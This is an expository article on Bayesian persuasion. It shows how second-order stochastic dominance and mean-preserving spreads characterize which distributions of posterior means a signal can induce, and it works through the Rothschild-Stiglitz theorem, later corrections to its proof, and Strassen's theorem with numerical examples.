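# Second-order stochastic dominance and mean-preserving spreads as tests of which information structures are feasible

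## What does it mean for an information structure to be feasible?

An information structure is a rule that sets how likely each possible message is for each possible value of an uncertain quantity. In a medical test, for example, patients who have the condition test positive with one probability, and patients who do not have it test positive with another. A school's grading policy is also an information structure, with ability as the uncertain quantity and grades as the messages. Economists study these rules because information changes what people do. The field that asks which rule an interested party would choose is called *information design* or *Bayesian persuasion*. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) reviews its applications, including bank stress tests, the placement of police patrols, and the software that routes drivers through traffic.

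A person who gets a message revises their estimate of an uncertain quantity. Before the message arrives, the revised estimate is itself random and has a probability distribution. That distribution is *feasible* if some information structure, meaning a rule for sending messages, can produce it. Strictly speaking, the term applies to the distribution rather than the information structure, since a designer can choose any rule but cannot produce every distribution of estimates.

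### State, signal and posterior mean

The *state*, written θ, is the uncertain quantity, such as the quality of a product. It is a number between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise. The *prior* is the distribution of the state before any information arrives. Its distribution function is F, where F(x) is the probability that the state is at most x. For instance, F(0.3) = 0.2 means that the state has a 20% chance of being 0.3 or lower.

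A *signal*, also called an experiment or an information structure, is a set of possible messages together with a probability distribution over those messages for each state. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) use this definition in *Bayesian Persuasion*. Another common description treats the message as a random variable that depends on the state and on additional randomness, as when an instrument reads the true value plus an error. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, shows that the two descriptions are interchangeable when all the sets involved are finite.

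The *sender* commits to a signal, and the *receiver* observes which one it is. Chance then picks the state, and the signal generates a message from it. The sender cannot suppress or alter the message, so the receiver can trust that it came from the chosen signal and apply Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence. This gives the receiver a *posterior belief*, a probability distribution over states given the message, and the receiver then acts.

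Liang works through a test for a condition that 1% of people have. The test comes out positive for 95% of those who have the condition and 5% of those who do not. Among 10,000 people, 100 have the condition and 95 of them test positive, as do 495 of the other 9,900. So 95 of the 590 people who test positive have the condition, and the posterior probability of having it after a positive result is about 0.16. After a negative result, it is 5 in 9,410, or about 0.0005.

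The *posterior mean* is the expected value of the state under the posterior belief, and it is the receiver's best single estimate of the state. If the state is 1 for a person with the condition and 0 for a person without it, the posterior means in this example are the two posterior probabilities just computed. *Constructive Blackwell's Theorem* (Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy, 2025) describes a two-step draw, in which a state is drawn from the prior and then a message is drawn from the signal's probabilities for that state. Each message leads to a posterior mean, so the signal and the prior together determine the distribution of the posterior mean. A *candidate distribution*, G, is a proposed distribution of the posterior mean. *The comparative statics of persuasion* (Curello and Sinander, 2022) defines a distribution as feasible, given a prior, if some signal induces it as the distribution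 of the posterior mean.

### The averaging requirement

One restriction holds for every signal. Suppose there are finitely many messages, and let Pr(s) be the probability of message s. The product Pr(s) × E[θ | s] is the contribution to the overall expected state from the occasions on which s arrives. Exactly one message arrives each time, so adding these contributions over all messages gives back the whole:

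Σ Pr(s) × E[θ | s] = E[θ].

This is the *law of iterated expectations*. Posterior means, weighted by how often they occur, average to the prior mean, even when there are infinitely many messages. In the medical example the weights are 590 and 9,410 in 10,000, and the sum is (95 + 5)/10,000, which is the 1% prior. Liang explains the intuition by asking why, if you expect more information to change your mind, you haven't changed it already.

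The same argument works for the probability of any event, not just for the mean. The posterior beliefs must therefore average to the entire prior, a condition that Kamenica and Gentzkow call Bayes plausibility. They also prove the converse. Take any finite list of beliefs, with weights, that averages to the prior, and assign one message to each belief. In state θ, send message s with probability

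(probability of θ under the belief attached to s) × (weight of s) / (prior probability of θ).

These numbers sum to 1 in each state because the beliefs average to the prior, and Bayes' rule gives the intended belief after each message.

In the best-known example from "Bayesian Persuasion", a judge believes a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3 and will convict at 0.5 or above. A prosecutor would like the judge to hold the belief 0.5 with probability 0.6 and the belief 0 with probability 0.4. These beliefs average to 0.3, the judge's initial belief, as they must. By the formula, the prosecutor needs an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant (0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1) and for three in seven innocent defendants (0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7). The judge then convicts 60% of the time, despite knowing how the investigation was designed.

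When the state has only two possible values, a distribution of posterior means is feasible if its average equals the prior mean. Kishishita and Tsujita (2026), in *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication*, study feedback on an employee whose potential is either low, L, or high, H. If q is the posterior probability of high potential, the posterior mean is (1 − q)L + qH, so each mean corresponds to exactly one belief. A distribution of posterior means that averages to the prior mean therefore gives a distribution of beliefs that averages to the prior belief, and some signal produces it.

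With three or more states, a posterior mean no longer determines a belief. A mean of 1/2 is compatible with certainty that the state is 1/2, with an even bet between 0 and 1, and with infinitely many other beliefs. To produce a candidate distribution G of posterior means, a signal must induce a belief for each value of G such that the beliefs average to the whole prior. If G has the correct average, that guarantees only that the beliefs match the prior's mean. Kamenica notes that a signal exists for every distribution of beliefs that averages to the prior, but not for every distribution of posterior means that averages to the prior mean.

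### Why work with posterior means

Averaging to the prior is the only requirement on a distribution of beliefs, but a distribution of posterior means must satisfy more than that. Posterior means are still useful because they are simpler to work with. If the state can take any value between 0 and 1, a belief about it is a whole function, and distributions over such functions are awkward to search through. The posterior mean is a single number, and in many problems nothing else about the belief affects anyone's decision.

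A buyer faces a price p for a product of unknown quality θ and gains θ − p from buying. If a message leaves the buyer with posterior mean m, the expected gain is m − p, and the buyer purchases when m is at least p. The buyer makes the same choice whether the quality is certain to be 0.6 or equally likely to be 0.2 or 1, because the mean is 0.6 in both cases. Sorokin (2026), in *Two-Sided Plausibility Constraints in Persuasion*, states more generally that the mean suffices for evaluating actions when the receiver's payoff from each action is *affine* in the state, meaning a constant plus a multiple of the state. The expected payoff is then the same constant plus the same multiple of m. The constant and the multiple may differ between actions.

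In a second common case, a forecaster picks a number a and loses (a − θ)². The expected loss after a message is (a − m)² plus the variance of the state under the posterior belief. The choice of a doesn't affect the variance, so the best forecast is m. The part of the loss that depends on a, which is a² − 2aθ, is affine in the state, although the full loss is not.

Reducing a sender's problem to posterior means requires a condition on the sender's preferences as well as on the receiver's behavior. *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion* (2026) covers the usual case, in which the receiver's action depends only on the posterior mean and the sender cares only about that action. A seller who earns p per sale fits this case, but a school that cares how far each student's job exceeds the student's ability does not, because the same placement is worth different amounts to the school depending on the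 student's ability.

Results about means also apply when payoffs depend on the expected value of some function of the state because, as Curello and Sinander point out, one can rename that function as the state. For example, if payoffs depend on the expected value of θ², and θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the new state θ² has distribution function √x and everything said about means applies to it. This does not work when a decision depends on two such expected values at once, or on something that is not an expected value, such as the median, which matters in some settings Arieli and colleagues mention. Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky (2025), in *Persuasion and Matching*, say that most of the field's progress has been in the case where the mean summarizes the belief, and that the general case is far less well understood.

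### A uniform state

Kamenica compares three signals about a state that is uniformly distributed on [0,1], so F(x) = x and the prior mean is 1/2.

- No disclosure. The sender transmits the same message in every state. The receiver learns nothing, and the posterior mean is always 1/2.
- Full disclosure. The message is the state itself. The posterior mean equals the state, so its distribution is the prior: uniform on [0,1].
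- A report of whether the state is above or below 1/2. After "below", the state is uniform on the lower half and its mean is 1/4. After "above", the mean is 3/4. Each message has probability 1/2, so G is 0 up to 1/4, then 1/2 up to 3/4, and 1 from there on.

All three average to 1/2. A fourth signal is informative but leaves the posterior mean unchanged. The sender reports whether the state lies in the middle half of the range, between 1/4 and 3/4, or in the two outer quarters. By symmetry, the posterior mean is 1/2 after either message. The distribution of posterior means is therefore the same as with no signal, and the buyer or the forecaster above would act exactly as if no message had come.

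Errors in the report move the estimates closer together. Suppose the above-or-below report is wrong with probability e, whatever the state. The posterior mean is then (1 − e) × 1/4 + e × 3/4 = 1/4 + e/2 after "below" and 3/4 − e/2 after "above". An error rate of 10% gives estimates of 0.30 and 0.70, which are still equally likely. At 50% the report is uninformative and both estimates are 1/2.

Suppose instead that the posterior mean is 0.22 or 0.78, with equal probability. The average is 1/2, as required, but this is not enough to show that some signal can produce these posterior means. Posterior means of 0 and 1, equally likely, also average to 1/2, and no signal produces them. Because the state is never below 0, a posterior mean of 0 requires certainty that the state is 0. This would have to happen half the time, but a uniform state has zero probability of being exactly 0.

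A second necessary condition, the law of total variance, rules out that extreme case but not the milder one. Liang states that the variance of the posterior mean equals the prior variance minus the average variance that remains after the message. The variance of the posterior mean therefore cannot exceed the prior variance, which for the uniform state is 1/12, or about 0.083. Estimates of 0 and 1 have variance 0.25, which is above this limit, while estimates of 0.22 and 0.78 have variance 0.28², or about 0.078, which is just below it.

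The candidate passes both checks, but that does not prove it feasible, because an infeasible distribution might pass them too. The signals tried so far don't help much either. The faulty above-or-below report would need an error rate of minus 6% to reach 0.22, but other signals can cut the range at a point other than 1/2, or mix states in any proportions without cutting it at all. Finding one signal that induces the candidate would prove it feasible, but proving it infeasible requires ruling out every signal, which cannot be done by trying them one at a time. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion*, use a comparison of integrals to characterize the distributions of posterior means that a signal can induce, which requires no search through signals.

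## What are second-order stochastic dominance and mean-preserving spreads, and when do they agree?

The comparison of integrals that Gentzkow and Kamenica use comes from the theory of choice under risk, where economists wanted a way to say that one gamble is riskier than another. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, asked when a random variable Y is "more variable" than a random variable X. They considered four answers:

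- Y is X plus noise, where the noise has mean zero at every value of X.
- Every risk averter prefers X to Y. A risk averter is a person with a concave utility function u, meaning that each extra unit adds no more utility than the one before. Such a person prefers X if E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)].
- Y has more weight in its tails than X. Moving probability from the center of X's distribution outward, without changing the mean, gives the distribution of Y.
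- Y has a larger variance than X.

Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that ranking distributions with the same mean by added noise, by the preferences of all risk-averse people, or by weight in the tails gives the same result, while ranking them by variance gives a different one.

Below, X has distribution function G and Y has distribution function F. These letters match the information problem, where G is the candidate, F is the prior, and the state equals the posterior mean plus an error. Rothschild and Stiglitz reverse the letters, using F for the less risky variable.

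They illustrate noise with a lottery ticket. X is a ticket that pays one of several prizes. Y is the same ticket, except that in place of some prizes the holder gets a further ticket whose expected value equals the prize. The noise must average zero at each value of X, which is a stronger requirement than being uncorrelated with X. Suppose X pays $0, $3 or $6 with equal probability, and the noise changes the payoff by +1, −2 and +1 in those three cases. The noise averages zero and is uncorrelated with X, but the sum pays $1, $1 or $7, and someone who mainly wants to avoid getting nothing prefers it to X.

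### A single spread and the integral conditions

From here on, X and Y lie between 0 and 1. Rothschild and Stiglitz define a single mean-preserving spread with four points, a₁ < a₂ < a₃ < a₄. Some probability moves from a₂ down to a₁ and some moves from a₃ up to a₄, in amounts that keep the mean the same. Nothing changes at other points. They define spreads similarly for densities, moving blocks of density instead of probability at single points.

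For example, let X be 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability, and let G be its distribution function. Move 0.2 of the probability from 0.4 to 0.2, and another 0.2 from 0.6 to 0.8. The new distribution function F is 0.2 higher than G between 0.2 and 0.4, equal to it between 0.4 and 0.6, and 0.2 lower between 0.6 and 0.8. Let I_F(x) be the area under F up to x, and define I_G(x) likewise. Then I_F(x) − I_G(x) rises from 0 to 0.04 between 0.2 and 0.4, stays at 0.04 until 0.6, and falls back to 0 at 0.8.

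Every single spread has this pattern, and it gives the *integral conditions*:

I_G(x) ≤ I_F(x) for every x between 0 and 1, and I_G(1) = I_F(1).

The areas have a direct meaning. An outcome y counts toward F(t) from t = y onward, so it adds x − y to the area up to x if y is below x, and nothing otherwise. Averaging over outcomes gives

I_F(x) = E[max(x − Y, 0)],

the average amount by which Y falls short of x. At x = 1 the shortfall is 1 − E[Y], so the equality at the upper end holds exactly when the two means are equal.

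If Y is riskier than X, and W is riskier than Y, then W should be riskier than X. A definition of risk based on a single spread fails this requirement. For example, suppose X is 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.8 with equal probability. One spread moves the lower pair to 0.1 and 0.4, and a second moves the upper pair to 0.6 and 0.9. After the first spread, the new distribution function is above the old one and then below it. After both, it is above, below, above and below again, so no single spread leads from X to the final distribution. The integral conditions still hold, because I_F − I_G rises to 0.025, returns to 0, and then does the same again. In general, the difference after several spreads is the sum of the differences from each one. Each of these is never negative and ends at zero, so their sum is too, and any chain of spreads satisfies the integral conditions. The harder question is whether the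 conditions guarantee that a chain exists.

### The theorem and its proof

Rothschild and Stiglitz's theorem is that the following are equivalent for any two distributions on [0,1]:

1. Y has the same distribution as X plus noise with mean zero at every value of X.
2. E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every concave u.
3. G and F satisfy the integral conditions.

They prove it in a circle, from noise to preferences, from preferences to integrals, and from integrals back to noise.

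The step from noise to preferences uses Jensen's inequality, by which the expected utility of a gamble is at most the utility of its mean when u is concave. If X takes the value x, adding the noise gives a gamble with mean x, so its expected utility is at most u(x). Averaging over the values of X gives E[u(Y)] ≤ E[u(X)]. For example, if u(x) = √x, a sure 0.25 has utility 0.5, while an even bet between 0 and 0.5 has expected utility of about 0.35.

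The preference condition implies the integral conditions, which we can prove by choosing particular utility functions. Both u(x) = x and u(x) = −x are concave, so people with either utility function must weakly prefer X, and the means are therefore equal. Next, fix a number y. As a function of x, max(y − x, 0) falls in a straight line until x reaches y and is zero from there on, so it is convex and its negative is concave. A person with utility −max(y − x, 0) weakly prefers X only if E[max(y − X, 0)] ≤ E[max(y − Y, 0)], which is I_G(y) ≤ I_F(y) by the formula for the areas. Since y can be any number, this gives all the integral conditions.

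Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack (2026), in *Extreme Points and Majorization*, prove that the integral condition implies the preference condition by approximating any concave u with a straight line plus positive multiples of these kinked functions. Checking the integral at each y therefore amounts to checking the preference of one simple risk averter, and if all of these risk averters prefer the same distribution, so does every other.

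The hardest step is going from integrals back to noise. Rothschild and Stiglitz start with variables that take finitely many values, and argue that a finite chain of spreads leads from G to F. They then show that each spread amounts to adding noise. In the example with 0.4 and 0.6, the noise at 0.4 must have mean zero, so outcomes there cannot move only down to 0.2. An outcome of 0.4 stays there with probability 0.6. If it moves, it goes to 0.2 with probability 2/3 and to 0.8 with probability 1/3, which averages 0.4. An outcome of 0.6 also stays with probability 0.6, but if it moves, it goes to 0.2 with probability 1/3 and to 0.8 with probability 2/3. The total probability that arrives at 0.2 is 0.2 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.2, as required.

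A table can describe one round of added noise, with each row giving the probabilities of the next value for one current value. The probabilities in each row sum to 1, and the average next value equals the current value. Multiplying the tables for two rounds gives a third table with the same two properties, so a finite chain of spreads is equivalent to one round of noise.

For distributions that take infinitely many values, Rothschild and Stiglitz cut [0,1] into n equal intervals and approximate F and G by step functions that still satisfy the integral conditions. They use the finite argument to construct noise for each approximation, then let n grow. The noise has mean zero at every value of X exactly when E[h(X) × noise] = 0 for every continuous function h, and this condition still holds in the limit.

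### A mistake in the chain of spreads

The part of this proof that builds the finite chain contains an error. Rothschild and Stiglitz take the first interval on which the step function F − G is positive and the first on which it is negative. They write that the positive interval ends strictly before the negative one begins. Rasmusen and Petrakis (1992) pointed out in *Defining the Mean-Preserving Spread* that the two intervals can touch, which happens when probability leaves a single point in both directions.

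The simplest case compares a sure 1/2 with an even bet on 0 and 1. Here I_G(x) is max(x − 1/2, 0) and I_F(x) is x/2, so the integral conditions hold. But no chain of four-point spreads can start from the sure 1/2, because a four-point spread has to take probability from two different points and the sure 1/2 has only one.

Rasmusen and Petrakis proposed a three-point spread, which moves probability from a middle point to one point on each side while keeping the mean the same. They showed that any four-point spread can be built from two three-point spreads. In the earlier example, the first moves 0.4 of the probability from the point 0.4, half to 0.2 and half to 0.6. The second moves 0.4 from the point 0.6, half to 0.4 and half to 0.8. Together they give the same result as before.

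They also claimed the reverse, that two four-point spreads add up to any three-point spread, and concluded that either definition would do. The arithmetic is right, but the first of the two spreads may take probability from a point that has none, and they noted themselves that the intermediate step could require negative probabilities. According to Abe (2024), in *On Rothschild-Stiglitz’s Characterization of Increasing Risk*, Deb and Seo showed in 2011 that the original claim about chains fails with four-point spreads and holds with three-point ones. In an earlier correction, *Increasing risk .1. A definition*, Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997) modified the spread and reported that all the conclusions of the 1970 paper still held. The error affected one lemma under one definition of a spread, and the three-way equivalence still holds.

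Rasmusen (2019), in *The Story of “Defining the Mean-Preserving Spread”*, recounts that Rothschild agreed by letter that there was "a glitch in our proof", but that the journal rejected the note correcting it. In 2000 its editor wrote to Rasmusen that the point was correct but that the editorial board did not think it merited publication.

Abe constructs the chain directly, starting from the less risky distribution. Each step uses the lowest point with too little probability relative to the target, the lowest point with too much, and the next point above that one with too little. The step moves probability from the middle point to the outer two, in proportions that preserve the mean, until one of the three points has the right amount.

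His example starts from probability 0.1 on each of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and 0.7 on 1. The target has probability 0.1 on each of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and 0.7 on 1. The table leaves out the probability on 1 because it never changes.

| Point | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.075 | 0.0875 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
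| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0125 | 0.1 |

In step 1, for example, the three points are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Since 0.3 is two-fifths of the way from 0.1 to 0.6, two-fifths of its probability goes to 0.6 and three-fifths to 0.1.

The procedure must end, because each step settles at least one point for good, and it cannot get stuck as long as the current distribution still satisfies the integral conditions against the target after each step. Below the middle point, the current distribution has no more probability than the target at any point, so its area is no larger. From the upper point onward, the spread leaves the areas unchanged. Between the two, the current distribution has at least as much probability as the target at each point, so the current area minus the target area is a convex function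 of x. This function is at most zero at both ends of the interval, so it is at most zero throughout.

Machina and Pratt (1997), in *Increasing Risk*, had already built a chain for any pair of distributions, using a more general spread that can move probability out of a whole interval at once. They draw a straight line across the curve I_G and replace the curve with the line wherever the line is higher. This moves all the probability between the two crossing points to those points. Abe shows that this method takes only two steps in his example, but the intermediate distribution puts probability on 0.7, a value found in neither the starting nor the target distribution. His own procedure uses only values found in at least one of the two.

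A more recent proof, by Kleiner and colleagues (2026), doesn't use chains. It shows that every spread of a given distribution is a mixture of simple ones. A simple spread moves all the probability inside certain intervals to their endpoints and leaves the rest in place. The noise is then easy to write down, because each point in an interval splits between the two endpoints in the proportions that keep its mean. Mixing these rules gives the noise for any other spread. Kleiner and colleagues trace the result to Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya's 1934 book on inequalities, and credit Strassen (1965) with its most general form. Rothschild and Stiglitz acknowledged in 1972 that parts of their theorem already existed in mathematics.

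### When the means differ

G *second-order stochastically dominates* F if every risk averter who prefers more to less weakly prefers G to F. This excludes someone with utility −x, who counts as a risk averter under Rothschild and Stiglitz's definition but prefers less to more. Without that utility function, the means need not be equal. The kinked functions −max(y − x, 0) never decrease in x, so they are still included, and the remaining condition is I_G(x) ≤ I_F(x) for every x, with no requirement of equality at the upper endpoint.

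A sure 0.6 dominates the uniform distribution on [0,1] in this sense. The areas are I_G(x) = max(x − 0.6, 0) for the sure 0.6 and I_F(x) = x²/2 for the uniform distribution. Up to 0.6, I_G is zero, so it is no larger than I_F. Beyond 0.6, I_F(x) − I_G(x) = ((1 − x)² + 0.2)/2, which is positive. At x = 1 this equals 0.1, the difference between the means. Anyone who prefers more to less and dislikes risk would choose the sure 0.6.

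The uniform distribution is nevertheless not a mean-preserving spread of a sure 0.6, because noise with mean zero can't lower the average from 0.6 to 0.5. Getting from the sure 0.6 to the uniform distribution requires subtracting 0.1 and then adding noise that is uniform between −1/2 and 1/2. In general, any distribution that G dominates is G plus a change that is never positive, plus noise with mean zero. A person who checked only for dominance would therefore accept a signal after which the estimate is always 0.6 when the state averages 0.5, which violates the law of iterated expectations.

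If the means are equal, the two notions agree. Gajdos and Weymark (2012), in *Introduction to inequality and risk*, list this among the standard equivalences, and the reason is short. Take any concave u whose slope is bounded, and add kx for a large enough number k. The sum is still concave and now increases in x. Since X and Y have the same mean, the extra term adds the same amount to both expected utilities and cannot alter the comparison. So if every risk averter who prefers more to less prefers X, every other risk averter does too. (Concave functions with unbounded slope are limits of functions with bounded slope.)

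Much of the economics literature uses "second-order stochastic dominance" to mean dominance with equal means. The term can also confuse readers because the dominant distribution is the less dispersed one. A feasible distribution of posterior means dominates the prior, and the prior is a mean-preserving spread of that distribution.

### Quantiles and majorization

Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya worked with lists of numbers. In the version in Arnold's *Majorization* (2007), one sorts two lists of equal length from smallest to largest. The first list *majorizes* the second if their totals are equal and, for every k, the sum of the first list's k smallest entries is no larger than the sum of the second's k smallest. For the three values that change in Abe's example, the more spread-out list, (0.1, 0.6, 0.9), majorizes (0.3, 0.5, 0.8), because its running sums are 0.1, 0.7 and 1.6, against 0.3, 0.8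 and 1.6.

For general distributions, the sorted list becomes the *quantile function*. F⁻¹(t) is the value with a share t of the distribution at or below it, so the quantile function of the uniform distribution is t itself, and a sure thing has a constant quantile function. The running sum of the smallest entries becomes the area under the quantile function from 0 to t. The integral conditions are then equivalent to

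∫₀ᵗ G⁻¹(s) ds ≥ ∫₀ᵗ F⁻¹(s) ds for every t between 0 and 1, with equality at t = 1.

Dividing by t shows that the lowest tenth of a signal's posterior means must average at least as much as the lowest tenth of states, and the same holds for any other share.

The inequality points the opposite way from I_G(x) ≤ I_F(x) because the area under F⁻¹ up to t, or quantile area, equals the largest value of t × x − I_F(x) over all x. A smaller I therefore gives a larger quantile area. The largest value occurs at x = F⁻¹(t), where a rectangle of width x and height t splits into the area under the distribution function and the area beside it. Conversely, I_F(x) is the largest value of t × x minus the quantile area over all t, so the two versions are equivalent.

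The flip causes confusion when authors apply the word "majorizes" to functions. In *Extreme Points and Majorization*, Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack (2021) say that a non-decreasing function f on [0,1] majorizes another, g, if the area under f from x to 1 is at least the area under g over the same interval for every x, and the total areas are equal. They point out that majorization between distribution functions runs opposite to majorization between quantile functions. For example, a sure thing has a flat quantile function, which is as little variation as a function can have, but its distribution function jumps from 0 to 1 all at once. The table gives the direction for each way of comparing G with F when F is a mean-preserving spread of G.

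| Comparison | Which one ranks higher |
|---|---|
| Second-order stochastic dominance | G |
| Expected value of every convex function (the *convex order*) | F |
| Majorization between distribution functions | G |
| Majorization between quantile functions | F |
| Lorenz curve | G |

The Lorenz curve plots the share of total income that the poorest fraction t of people receive, which is the area under the quantile function up to t, divided by the mean. Atkinson used it to compare income distributions in the same 1970 issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory* as Rothschild and Stiglitz's article. Gajdos and Weymark explain that when two distributions have equal means, the integral conditions hold exactly when one Lorenz curve lies nowhere below the other. If the means differ, multiplying each curve by its distribution's mean makes the comparison equivalent to second-order dominance. For the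 sure 0.6 and the uniform distribution, the multiplied curves are 0.6t and t²/2, and the first is never lower.

### Pairs that no one can rank

The integral conditions give a *partial order*. The relation is transitive, and two different distributions are never spreads of each other, but many pairs with the same mean cannot be ranked. Let X be 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability, and let Y be 0, 1/2 or 1 with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Both have mean 1/2. The area under the CDF up to x = 0.3 is 0 for X and 0.03 for Y, but up to x = 0.5 it is 0.1 for X and 0.05 for Y. Neither distribution has the smaller area at every x, so neither is a spread of the other.

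Risk averters then disagree. A person who needs 0.3 and gets nothing from any excess has utility min(x, 0.3), and prefers X because its expected utility is 0.30, against 0.27 for Y. A person who needs 0.5 has utility min(x, 0.5), and prefers Y because its expected utility is 0.45, against 0.40 for X. Rothschild and Stiglitz note that risk averters disagree like this whenever the areas cross.

Unlike mean-preserving spreads, variance ranks every pair of random variables with the same mean. A mean-preserving spread never lowers the variance, because x² is convex, but a larger variance does not imply a spread. Rothschild and Stiglitz show that the ranking by variance matches the ranking by expected utility only if the utility function is quadratic. For any other concave function, the two rankings put some pairs of variables with equal means in opposite orders.

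Among distributions on [0,1] with mean m, the sure value m has the smallest area at every x, and every other distribution is a spread of it. The bet that pays 1 with probability m and 0 otherwise has the largest area, (1 − m)x, at every x, and is a spread of every other distribution.

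## Which distributions of posterior means can a signal produce?

A distribution G of posterior means is feasible, meaning that some signal produces it, exactly when the prior F is a mean-preserving spread of G. Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that this is equivalent to the integral conditions I_G(x) ≤ I_F(x) for every x and I_G(1) = I_F(1).

### The state as an estimate plus an error

Let M be the posterior mean after a message arrives. The state θ equals M plus an error, θ − M. The error averages zero after each message because M is the average of the state given that message. If several messages lead to the same posterior mean, the error averages zero after each of them, so it has mean zero at every value of M. The prior is therefore a mean-preserving spread of G, the distribution of M, so every feasible distribution meets the conditions.

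If the state is uniform on [0, 1] and a signal reports whether it is above or below 1/2, the posterior mean M is 1/4 or 3/4 and the error is uniform between −1/4 and 1/4. If the report is wrong 10% of the time, M is 0.30 or 0.70 and the error after each report is lopsided. After "below", the state averages 0.05 less than M when the report is right and 0.45 more when it is wrong, so the error still averages zero.

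Posterior means are less spread out than the states, even when the signal is a reading from a noisy instrument. Each reading is the state plus an error, so readings are more spread out than states. But a receiver who knows that the instrument is unreliable moves extreme readings back toward the prior mean when estimating the state.

### One table, two readings

The other half of the theorem requires building a signal. Suppose the candidate gives probability g_i to the value m_i and the prior gives probability f_j to the state θ_j, with finitely many of each. Rothschild and Stiglitz describe the noise with a matrix whose entry c_ij is the probability that adding noise to m_i gives θ_j. The distribution in row i has mean m_i, and summing g_i × c_ij over i gives f_j.

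In their setting, row i is the lottery that replaces the prize m_i. In the information problem, the same row is a posterior belief, namely what the receiver thinks about the state after message i. The last requirement on the matrix then says that the beliefs average to the prior, so the formula behind the prosecutor's investigation applies. In state θ_j, the signal sends message i with probability

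g_i × c_ij / f_j.

The belief after message i is then row i, whose mean is m_i, and the message arrives with probability g_i, as the candidate requires.

The probability that message i and state θ_j occur together is p_ij = g_i × c_ij. Dividing each row of p by its total gives a posterior belief, and dividing each column by its total gives the signal.

Suppose the state is 0, 1/2 or 1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and a candidate distribution puts the posterior mean at 1/4 or 3/4 with equal probability. The areas are as follows.

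| x | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I_G(x) | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| I_F(x) | 0 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 5/16 | 1/2 |

Both curves are straight between these points, so I_G never exceeds I_F and the candidate is feasible.

The curves touch at 1/2, and this determines the signal. I_F(1/2) is the average amount by which the state falls short of 1/2, and I_G(1/2) is the same average for the estimate. If some message left both 0 and 1 possible, the high state would offset part of the shortfall of the low one within the estimate, and I_G(1/2) would be strictly smaller than I_F(1/2). So no message can mix 0 with 1. A message with mean 1/4 must mix 0 and 1/2 evenly, and a message with mean 3/4 must mix 1/2 and 1 evenly. The joint probabilities are then:

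| | State 0 | State 1/2 | State 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Low" (mean 1/4) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| "High" (mean 3/4) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Total | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |

Dividing each column by its total gives the rule. The signal is "low" whenever the state is 0, "high" whenever the state is 1, and either one with probability 1/2 when the state is 1/2. The probability of "low" is therefore 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2. After "low", the probability of state 0 is (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2 and the probability of state 1/2 is also 1/2, so the posterior mean is 1/4. By symmetry, the posterior mean after "high" is 3/4.

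### Why the table always exists

A chain of spreads from G to F yields the matrix, but Armbruster (2016) gets it in one step in *A Short Proof of Strassen's Theorem Using Convex Analysis*. The entries p_ij must be non-negative and satisfy these linear equations: the row totals are g_i, the column totals are f_j, and the sum of p_ij × (θ_j − m_i) along each row is zero. By Farkas' lemma, a basic result in linear programming, such a system has either a non-negative solution or a certificate, a set of numbers that proves it has none.

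Armbruster shows that the certificate describes a concave utility function, the minimum of several straight lines at each point, with which a risk averter strictly prefers F to G. If F is a mean-preserving spread of G, no risk averter has that preference, so there is no certificate and the table exists.

The negative of the function is the maximum of several straight lines, which is the best expected payoff of a receiver who chooses among actions whose payoffs are affine in the state. So if no signal produces a candidate distribution, some receiver would earn more by acting on estimates drawn from it than by learning the state itself.

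Under the three-state prior, no signal can produce estimates of 0.2 and 0.8 with equal probability. If one did, a buyer facing a price of 1/2 would buy after 0.8 and gain 0.3 half the time, or 0.15 on average. A buyer who knows the state gains only when it is 1, and earns 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.125 on average, and no signal can be worth more than knowing the state. With equally likely estimates of 1/4 and 3/4, the buyer earns exactly 0.125, so no wider pair of equally likely estimates is feasible.

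### Strassen's theorem and the missing step

When the distributions have infinitely many possible values, a coupling, meaning a pair of random variables (X, Y) with X distributed as G and Y distributed as F, replaces the table. Strassen (1965), in *The Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals*, showed which sequences of distributions can belong to a *martingale*, a sequence of random variables in which the expected next value always equals the current one. For two distributions, a coupling in which Y averages x whenever X = x exists if and only if F is a mean-preserving spread of G.

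A signal has to be informative about the actual state, but the theorem only supplies two new random variables, one of which has the same distribution as the state, as Sinander (2026) points out in *Not Strassen's theorem*. Suppose that the three-state prior describes a product that already exists. Someone could toss a coin to choose between 1/4 and 3/4, then toss another to add or subtract 1/4. The sum is 0, 1/2 or 1 with the same probabilities as in the prior, and its mean given the first toss is the number that toss chose. But a buyer learns nothing about the product from the first toss. Rothschild and Stiglitz gave a similar warning about their own definition, in which Y has the same distribution as X plus noise but need not equal X plus noise.

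Conditioning the coupling on the state turns it into a signal. For each state θ, let K_θ be the distribution function of X given Y = θ under the coupling. When the state is θ, the message is the u-quantile of K_θ, where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the state. The message and the state then have the same joint distribution as Strassen's pair, so the posterior mean after message m is m. Sinander uses Kallenberg's transfer theorem to construct the signal.

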